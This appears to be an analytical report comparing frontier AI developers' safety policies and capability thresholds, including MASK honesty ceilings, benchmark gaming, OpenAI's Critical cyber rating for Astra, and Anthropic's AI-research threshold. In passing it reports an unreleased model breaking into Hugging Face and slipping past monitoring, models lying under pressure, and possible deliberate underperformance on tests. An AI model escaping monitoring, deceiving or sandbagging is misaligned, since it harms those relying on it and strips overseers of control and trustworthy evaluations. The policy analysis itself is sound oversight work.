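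The 2023 policy had no number for biological weapons and other misuse, because Anthropic was still working out the tests with outside experts. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 2.0 to 15 October 2024, almost thirteen months after the first. Later versions describe the main thresholds in words.

### A coding score that starts the testing

Magic had not yet trained a frontier model, and a full set of tests for dangerous abilities is a lot of work for a company whose models may be harmless. Its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness Policy therefore uses a simpler test to decide when the company must start the full set.

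Magic uses LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, as a simple screening test. As METR quotes the policy, if a model scores above 50% at the end of a training run, Magic commits to adding "a full system of dangerous capabilities evaluations" and planned safeguards before substantial further development and before public release. If the evaluations aren't ready when a model crosses the threshold, Magic must halt development until they are. Scores on Magic's private benchmarks can also trigger these commitments.

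Magic describes the dangers themselves in words. It lists cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication and possibly biological weapons, each with an illustrative level. One level for cyberattacks is a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws at least tenfold. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers behind the frontier, has a similar design. A company runs low-cost tests while its models stay below a "General Capability Threshold", and adopts more thorough tests and safeguards once they reach it.

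A coding score is weak evidence of what a model knows about biology. For a company that builds coding models, the more likely error is a false alarm, where the model programs well but knows little about viruses. Magic would then build some tests before it needed them. A fixed score also falls further behind the frontier every year, so Magic might have to build the tests for a model that its rivals had long overtaken. Doing this work early would be expensive for a small company, but not dangerous.

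SaferAI, in its assessment of the policy, calls the 50% line seemingly arbitrary, which is fair because a line at 45% or 55% would have served about as well. The policy still contained the clause when METR compared company policies again in December 2025.

### Ceilings on lying and on restricted answers

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) came out in February 2025. It applied only to future models that xAI had not begun to develop, and xAI planned to update it within three months. The next version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated 20 August, six months later. It set two conditions for releasing a model:

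- The model must lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty.
- It must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries on a private test of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

Both tests measure behaviour, so this rule, unlike Anthropic's and Magic's, doesn't become stricter as models become more able. It sets the same two ceilings for a model that knows little chemistry as for one that could guide a weapon-maker. xAI also listed several tests of ability, including the Virology Capabilities Test and Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, but attached no thresholds to them. It said it planned to add more thresholds.

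The MASK benchmark compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A model might correctly say that a medicine has a side effect when asked neutrally, then deny it when told to act as the seller. This distinguishes lying from ignorance, because a model that is mistaken will be wrong both times.

The commentary *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". xAI uses the test on the grounds that a tendency to deceive may make a loss of control more likely. The two are somewhat connected, because people can supervise a truthful model more easily. But MASK measures whether a model gives in to pressure, while concerns about loss of control are mostly about a model that misleads people for its own goals. Even if the test is relevant, the threshold is hard to defend, because a model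 that lies in 49% of these situations meets the condition and xAI did not explain why half was acceptable.

The ceiling on restricted queries is closer to the harm, because the questions resemble those a weapon-maker might ask. It is still lenient, since a model just under it would answer almost five of every hundred such questions. xAI also did not say how many questions the test has or whether the testers try to get round the model's safeguards, which could change the answer rate a great deal. Even so, the ceiling is a measurable threshold for safeguards, so SaferAI's graders seem to go too far in writing that no company specifies one.

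xAI published xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), its report on that model's testing, on the same date as the framework and wrote it under the framework's terms. By April 2026, however, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) was describing tests on "a modified version of the MASK dataset". The modified version could be easier or harder than the original, so a score on it doesn't directly show whether a model meets a ceiling set on MASK.

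One publicly listed score is very close to the ceiling. LLM Stats' *MASK*, a page that tracks results on the test, gives Grok 4.1 Thinking 0.510 but doesn't make clear whether this is the rate of honesty or of lying. The model is over xAI's 50% ceiling if 0.510 is the rate of lying, but just under it if 0.510 is the rate of honesty, since the model would then lie at most 49% of the time. The listing is therefore not evidence of a breach, but it shows how little room there was for error. On a test with 1,000 questions, a model with a true lying rate of 51% would score below 50% about one time in four by chance, and xAI had set no margin to allow for this.

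xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a rewrite dated 30 December to comply with California's SB 53, kept both ceilings and repeated the plan to add more. Because that law requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, a number that xAI had chosen freely could now carry legal weight.

Six months later, xAI dropped both ceilings, which had lasted just over ten months. The rules for accepting risk in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective 30 June, mention neither MASK nor a numerical ceiling. The final decision instead reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", and the framework does not state the size of its safety margins. The new version borrows much of its terminology from the EU code of practice. The old ceilings alone could not have met the code's requirement for capability-based risk tiers,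 because both measured behaviour rather than capability.

### Relative scores and growth rates

G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, uses scores without setting a fixed number. According to the passage METR quotes, G42 compares its model with another organisation's model that evaluators found to be definitively below a capability threshold. If G42's model does worse on the relevant open-source benchmarks, G42 presumes it is below the threshold too. If the early tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, G42 studies the model in depth.

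Comparing a new model with one already cleared spares a smaller developer from repeating others' work, and the threshold can rise as evaluators clear more capable models. But the comparison is reliable only if the original finding was sound and the benchmarks cover the relevant abilities. A model trained heavily on biology might score below the comparison model on a broad science test and still be more dangerous. Weak elicitation also works in G42's favour, because it lowers the model's score and so helps keep it under the threshold.

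Naver, the South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. A sixfold increase has no clear meaning on most tests, because a model that already scores 50% can't score six times higher. Naver suggests using the amount of computing as an indicator instead, on the grounds that larger systems usually perform better.

Some policies contain a number but no test. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. METR's comparison covers only twelve companies and leaves out other developers, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so there may be more numerical thresholds in policies it doesn't cover.

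| Rule | Ability or behaviour | Public or private test | Margin | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: at least half of the tasks passed, with one success in ten tries enough | Ability | Five sample tasks public | Sixfold effective compute, as an aim | Pause training unless the next level's security is ready |
| Magic, 2024: above 50% on LiveCodeBench | Ability | Public, with a private alternative | No stated size, but the line starts the testing for danger | Build full tests and safeguards before much more development or any release |
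| xAI, 2025: lying rate below 1 in 2 on MASK | Behaviour | Public, later modified | None | Condition of release |
| xAI, 2025: fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | Behaviour | Private | None | Condition of release |
| G42: below a model already found to be under the threshold | Ability | Public | None stated | Presumed below the threshold |

### Whether outsiders can check the number

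Most of these rules are difficult for outsiders to check, although the usual argument for a bare number is that anybody can check it. LiveCodeBench is public, but Magic's threshold applies at the end of a training run, when only Magic has the model. Anthropic published detailed sample tasks, including how an evaluator should judge success, but ten attempts at each of the five tasks could cost up to $50,000, and the tester would need a version of the model trained not to refuse. Nobody outside xAI can repeat its test on restricted queries without the questions.

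xAI's ceiling on MASK comes closest to a limit that outsiders can check. The test has 1,000 public scenarios, and xAI sells access to its models, so a researcher could run the original version and compare the result with xAI's own. The researcher would still need to know which instructions xAI had given the model and how xAI had modified the test.

A numerical threshold settles whether a score has crossed it, but people can still disagree about the wording around it. Magic must have "adequate" tests before it continues, and can decide what is adequate. Anthropic could rule that its own test had been too cautious. xAI introduced its thresholds as ones it "may utilize", and SaferAI gave it 10% for its procedures for deciding whether to release a model, the joint lowest mark of the twelve. Overall, xAI scored 16% and Magic 11%, both below the median of 18%. A policy with numbers can evidently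 still be weak in most other ways, but these grades don't show that numbers are harmful, because they cover 65 criteria, many of them about governance.

Numbers make it easier to see when a company changes its mind. A comparison of xAI's December and June frameworks shows that the ceilings have gone. But a company that has promised to act on "meaningful uplift" can raise its bar for what is meaningful without changing the policy's wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly argues that explicit limits on acceptable risk give outsiders a reference point if standards slip.

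### Training towards the number

The objection that developers can train towards a test applies most strongly to MASK. *The MASK Benchmark*, a post that presents the test, reports that telling a model to "always be honest" improved its honesty by about 12%, and that adjusting the model's internal activity improved it by about 14% in some cases. Neither method stopped the lying, but a model slightly over xAI's ceiling might need only one extra sentence in its *system prompt* (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a user's first message) to get under the ceiling. xAI lists such an instruction among its safeguards.

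Adding the instruction to the system prompt isn't necessarily cheating. If it stays there whenever people use the model, they get a more honest model and the better score is accurate. But the score may not apply when business customers write their own system prompts, or when a thief who stole the weights leaves the instruction out.

xAI also trains against deception directly. A second model judges how bad the behaviour is, and the training process lowers the reward accordingly, sometimes in situations designed to provoke the behaviour. This is a sensible way to make a model more honest in general, though a good MASK score means less if those situations closely resemble the test.

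Anthropic's 2023 rule largely avoided this problem by requiring testers to train the model for the kind of tasks in the test, which raised its score and made a warning more likely. Magic has some of the same protection because holding down a coding score would damage its product. Magic's number is therefore probably one of the hardest in the table to manipulate, although it has the loosest connection to harm.

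A loose connection between a score and dangerous abilities matters more when the score helps decide whether a model is released. Crossing Magic's threshold only starts a search for dangerous abilities, and the results of that search are supposed to determine what happens next. xAI's limits were criteria for release. A model could meet both limits and still have dangerous abilities that neither test measures, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, for which xAI had listed a test but set no limit.

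## Company policies that describe a capability in words

Most companies define the threshold by describing what a model could help someone do. For example, a model meets OpenAI's lower threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The definition includes no score, so although OpenAI runs many tests, the results only help people decide whether a model meets it.

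A threshold described in words can cover dangers that a fixed test leaves out. For a threshold about cyberattacks, for example, any sign of that ability counts, from a benchmark score to a real break-in. But people can easily disagree about whether a model's help was "meaningful", which is harder to settle than whether a score is below 50%.

### From a quick test to a decision

If Larkspur described its threshold in words but kept its 200-question test, a model that scored 30% would almost certainly be below the threshold, and the launch would go ahead. Under the old rule, a score of 70% was enough by itself to delay the launch, but now it would only start an investigation.

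OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy, describes such a process. OpenAI first runs a set of automated tests on every covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. The framework doesn't include these scores. The biology tests cover five stages of developing a weapon, from the first idea to its release, and also check whether the model can use tools, for example to order materials online.

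Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, an attack by human experts or a test by an outside organisation. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the group may end its review at that point. A high score doesn't commit the group to a particular finding, because the group relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

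The automated tests therefore serve mainly to rule out a capability, and they are only as reliable as the elicitation behind them. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools available, and still treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, the framework calls for a cautious upper estimate of its real score.

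Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds that are meant to give warning when a model may reach the real threshold before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind can test more often or adjust the alert threshold. The alert can draw on expert opinion as well as scores. Once a model triggers an alert, staff and, where needed, outside experts assess how close the model is to the real threshold and prepare a response.

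Google DeepMind doesn't repeat the full assessment for every model update. It first checks whether the update has made the model materially more capable, partly by using general benchmarks. Scores on these benchmarks can therefore affect whether the company tests for dangerous abilities again, much as in Magic's policy, though Google DeepMind sets no fixed threshold.

All three companies make the final decision internally, but they differ in how clearly they identify who makes it. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". Anthropic names the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,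 a separate body that helps oversee the company.

### What the thresholds cover

The three companies set two levels each for biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's also cover radiological and nuclear ones.

| Level | What the model could do | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats | Stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
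| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making one without human help | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Help people with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Assess the risk and apply safeguards in proportion |
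| Google DeepMind, critical level | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Stronger security, and a written safety argument before outside release |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve its level 3 protections |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and advise governments on detection |

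All three companies measure a model's help against a fixed baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best models of 2023. Because the baseline is fixed, small gains from one model to the next still add up. But it becomes harder to test against over time, because researchers in 2026 can't easily find volunteers who work as people did in 2021.

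Some of the wording is fairly precise. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, and it describes the team using the model as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Perhaps a few hundred people worldwide have the expertise the model would replace. These details leave less room to disagree about whether a model meets a threshold, but nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question.

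OpenAI uses the same two levels for cyberattacks and for AI that speeds up AI research. High means that a model makes existing kinds of severe harm significantly more likely, and Critical means that it could create a new kind with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can do one of two things without human help:

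- find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems
- invent and carry out new attack strategies against well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

Google DeepMind defines its critical level for cyberattacks much more briefly, as enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. That level could correspond to OpenAI's High, its Critical or something in between. The Michael Dukakis Institute raises this problem about OpenAI's Critical rating, which it says relies on OpenAI's own threshold, scale and assessment. Similar-sounding labels are not enough for a customer or regulator to safely compare two companies' ratings.

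The companies also disagree about which capabilities their policies should cover. Google DeepMind has an exploratory level for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risk didn't meet its criteria.

The policies also differ in what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only before a model's external release, whereas OpenAI's Critical level also applies during development. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to the fourth of five levels on the research organisation RAND's scale, which even well-resourced attackers would find hard to defeat, but it doesn't promise to reach that level by itself.

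### Acting when the answer is unclear

Rule-out tests can leave a company unable to show either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. Anthropic faced this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In a trial described in the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average with the model's help, while those with only the internet scored 25%, an uplift ratio of about 2.5. The model helped substantially with written plans, but producing a working weapon takes much more than a good plan.

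Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) presented the new protections as a precaution. One set made the weights harder to steal, and the other aimed to stop people using Claude for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

An earlier change to Anthropic's policy made this outcome more likely. Under its 2023 policy, the company could proceed with a model that passed too few tasks in pre-set tests. In October 2024, it replaced those tests with a requirement to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds, so inconclusive evidence counted against releasing a model without stronger protections.

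OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. At its launch in July 2025, OpenAI rated the agent High in biology and chemistry, although the company acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had some time to prepare, since it had announced a month earlier that its models were approaching that level.

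Google DeepMind's alert thresholds sit below its critical levels and allow a smaller, earlier response. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. It planned to test for the ability more often and speed up work on safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, later reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

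Applying safeguards can make sense even when the evidence that a model has crossed a threshold is weak. Let p be the probability that it has crossed the threshold, C the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and L the loss from leaving a dangerous model without safeguards. Applying them is better on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (C + L). If L is 20 times C, applying them is better on average whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%.

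But the company pays for the safeguards, while other people would suffer most of the harm. A company that counted only its own losses might treat L as twice C and wait to act until the probability was above 33%. Honest experts who agree on the evidence could therefore disagree about whether to act because they weigh the losses differently.

Precaution also gets harder as the required response becomes more drastic. Anthropic had protections ready for Claude Opus 4, so a false alarm would have cost it some money and annoyed some users. OpenAI's written policy, by contrast, calls for halting development at its Critical level.

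### Astra and the Critical level

In December 2025, OpenAI was preparing for models that would reach High in cybersecurity. In August 2026, it had to apply its Critical level for the first time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical for an unreleased model called Astra, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Although OpenAI hadn't finished testing, it paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

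On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring used extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing it monitored. Only part of this response was due to Astra's rating. In July, a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

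OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and confirmed that it met the Critical threshold. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of exploiting security flaws. Neither score is enough to determine whether the model met the threshold, because a perfect score shows that the test was too easy to measure the model's limits, and OpenAI's framework doesn't specify what 42.4% on the harder test means.

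The expert testing was closer to the wording of the threshold. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. Because these were real programs, the result is stronger evidence of danger than a practice exercise. Somebody still had to judge whether Astra could do the same in "many" critical systems.

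In its 7 August announcement, OpenAI had also promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities. Outside tests can add evidence, but under the framework OpenAI still decides whether that evidence shows a Critical capability.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. In the framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It stopped some work on Astra, continued other work under new controls, and released the model within a month. If those controls counted as the required safeguards, the halt could end as soon as OpenAI had specified them. Otherwise, the partial pause fell short of the promise.

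*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary on the new version, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical models. In the framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but on 18 August the update was still only a plan. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building.

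The planned changes would add duties during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to implement this. The change would tighten the policy, but OpenAI proposed it after the release where it was most needed.

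OpenAI released the model but at first let only a group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI said these limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems. Erring on the side of caution therefore hinders some of the people the rule is meant to protect.

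### How a company can move its own line

A company can change a threshold openly, by publishing a new version, or quietly, by interpreting the old words differently. Some published changes have made policies stricter, and others have made them looser. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, highlights that the company made its policy stricter by adding the earlier tracked levels and raising its recommended security for models that people could misuse.

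Anthropic's changelog contains several changes in the other direction. In October 2024, the self-replication threshold, with its five sample tasks, became a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing but no longer requires stronger protections, because Anthropic had decided that these abilities didn't justify them at the levels it first considered. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin because the science couldn't support such a precise figure, and moved from testing every three months to every six because the faster schedule left too little time to improve the tests. These reasons are all plausible, but every change also gave Anthropic more freedom.

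On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state. It activated the standard eight days later. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected that danger. The argument may be correct, but the timing gives outsiders reason to be suspicious.

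When a threshold is described in words, it can be hard to tell whether a change loosens it. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's second weapons threshold, as METR quotes it, covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The current version covers models that a well-funded team could use in place of a world-leading specialist. A model might speed up a state programme considerably without replacing such a specialist, so the new threshold could be harder to reach. But it also covers teams without state backing, which could make it easier to reach.

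Google DeepMind can move its alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense if the threshold was set too low, but it also lets the company decide that an inconvenient warning came too early.

OpenAI's 2025 rewrite loosened its release rule less than it seemed to. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with suitable precautions. But the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while High describes the model's ability before them. A more lasting problem is that the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without defining what is sufficient. One reader might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of severe harm, while another might insist on one in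 a million. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticises the missing level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### When a rival releases first

All three policies allow a company to take its competitors' conduct into account. METR's original 2023 proposal already had an exception for dangerous competition.

OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune's summary, that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival already had, is roughly right but leaves out these conditions.

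The argument for such a clause is that safeguards on OpenAI's model would drive away customers but do little to stop an attacker who can use a rival's equally capable model that lacks them. The argument depends on the two models being equivalent, but one might be better at a crucial step, cheaper, or easier to use. The rival might also fix its safeguards later.

OpenAI's requirement that it stay more protective than its rival keeps two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other. But a third company with almost no safeguards could still lower the standard for the whole industry. If it releases a comparable model, the others can reduce their safeguards to just above its level, as long as they judge that the total risk would hardly change.

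Google DeepMind's provisions are looser. When it assesses the risk of a release, it can consider whether similar models are already available with weaker safeguards. It can also accept security that only matches what other companies apply to comparable models. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't promise to announce when these comparisons have affected a decision. It recommends much stronger security for a model that could fully automate a team of its AI researchers, but adds that the whole field must adopt that security.

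Anthropic went further in its February 2026 rewrite. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping its own models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". If a comparison with other developers plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also publish its reasoning, apart from redactions, and acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

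Anthropic's policy also includes commitments that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all the leading competitors can make a strong case for safety, it will delay development as needed until it matches them. It makes a similar commitment for when it has a clear lead. Both commitments apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, so a model that could help make a biological weapon wouldn't trigger them through that capability alone.

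These promises address the fear that caution only benefits less careful rivals, but they require information that companies seldom have. Anthropic admits that it will often be unable to tell whether the conditions apply. A company under commercial pressure can usually find some reason to doubt a competitor's safeguards, and under this clause a company with such doubts doesn't have to wait.

### What judgement catches and what it misses

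The strongest evidence for relying on judgement is that companies have sometimes acted against their commercial interests when no published numerical threshold required it. OpenAI slowed work on Astra after a few days of preliminary results, although it could have continued normal development until it had the final scores.

Another case is from August 2026, when OpenAI was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller training runs and tests had provided more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

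A rule based only on dangerous abilities wouldn't have required that evidence, because that evidence concerns behaviour. OpenAI's three main risk categories all concern ability, and Mowshowitz had objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. The hold shows that OpenAI's staff could look beyond those categories. But OpenAI didn't specify how much evidence would be enough to start the run, so outsiders can't tell whether it will apply the same standard next time.

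The known cases also give a flattering picture of companies' judgement. A company announces when it adds safeguards or delays a model, but it has little reason to publicise a borderline case in which it decided to do nothing. Outsiders usually learn of those decisions only if something goes wrong.

The Hugging Face break-in was one such case. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, which didn't include the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model it had rated High in cybersecurity. Staff no longer have to suspect a particular model before they monitor it, but they still have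 to judge which models are at least as capable as Sol.

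## Anthropic's AI research threshold, 2024 to 2026

One of Anthropic's thresholds applies when AI begins to speed up AI development. It depends on judgement even more than the others because it concerns how fast AI research is moving. Anthropic introduced the threshold in October 2024 and reworded it four times. In November 2026, the company determined that it had met the threshold, though no test score settled the question.

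If each AI model helps researchers build a better one, progress could keep accelerating. Anthropic originally worried that such progress would outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. It later added that automating AI research could very quickly bring on the other dangers in its policy, including weapons.

### Four rewordings

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the October 2024 threshold as covering "AI systems that can significantly advance AI development". In March 2025, Anthropic split this threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute.

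The lower level was easier to test, since a company can give a model the tasks it would give a new recruit. But Anthropic removed it in the February 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new threshold covered AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers". In practice, Anthropic would consider it met when a model could produce as much AI progress in one year as had taken two years between 2018 and 2024. A model that could do a junior researcher's whole job might therefore have met the old threshold while falling far short of the new one.

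Anthropic revised this working definition in April and again on 8 July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- It observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

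Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing and training methods each improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow ninefold twice in that year, or 81-fold.

The doubled rate must also be twice the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and twice the rate it would expect now without that help.

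The July revision settled a disagreement about what counts as acceleration. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace because the easy ideas had run out, but AI tools restored it. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not count this as meeting the threshold, because a steady pace gives little reason to expect runaway progress. That reasoning is sound, but it means the company could rely on AI for most of its research and still be below the threshold, provided that the overall pace stayed steady and the models could not yet replace the whole staff. The change took effect a week before the date on which Anthropic based its next risk assessment.

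| Version | Line | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards |
| March 2025 | Lower level: AI can automate entry-level research. Higher level: AI can dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute | Required safeguards for each level |
| February 2026 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Measures planned by Anthropic, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
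| July 2026 | AI could replace the research staff, or progress has doubled or is expected to, plausibly because of AI | The same as in February |

The consequences of reaching the threshold changed more than the threshold itself. Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. It then separated its own plans from its recommendations for every leading developer, and said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

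### From tests to staff surveys

Rule-out tests were enough while models were poor researchers, because a model that can't repeat somebody else's experiment is not close to automating a laboratory.

CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. In its time-horizon tests, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. Anthropic concluded that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

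Anthropic had begun to prepare for this before its tests failed. In October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a practice report on the risk that the company's models would act against its interests, the kind of report that the policy might require once a model crossed a later threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it expected its next models to come close to the research threshold and promised a sabotage risk report for each future frontier model. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) describes the 53-page report on Opus 4.6 that followed in February. Because Anthropic wrote the reports early, it did not have to prove that each new model was still below the research threshold.

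Anthropic still had to make some argument about research. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, citing a staff survey as part of its evidence. In May, METR (2026) found faults in the survey. In the updated version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support that conclusion.

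Asking staff is reasonable when no useful tests remain. People who use a model every day notice weaknesses that no benchmark covers, such as the model losing track of a project after a few days. But they can only guess how long the work would have taken without the model, and they work for the company whose plans depend on their answers.

Even an honest and accurate answer would be hard to use, because the survey measures how much faster people work, while the threshold concerns how much faster AI improves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much the two can differ. Progress comes partly from more computing and partly from better methods, and AI researchers mainly speed up the methods. In Anthropic's example, computing grows threefold a year regardless, so reaching 81-fold growth requires methods to improve 27-fold instead of threefold,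 which is three years of improvement in one. Cotra estimates that methods would need to improve two to three times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and AI doesn't supply more of it. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, so a two- to threefold improvement requires a four- to ninefold speed-up. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required speed-up further. Cotra roughly estimates that keeping progress at double the old rate takes a tenfold speed-up. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

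Under the same assumptions, if everybody at the company truthfully reported working twice as fast, methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two), and overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. That is well below the threshold. Cotra calls the estimates very uncertain, and different assumptions about the importance of experiments would change them considerably.

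### Measuring the slope

Anthropic's alternative was to measure progress directly with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't depend on any single test staying difficult. The threshold concerns how many points the best models gain on the index in a year, rather than how high they score.

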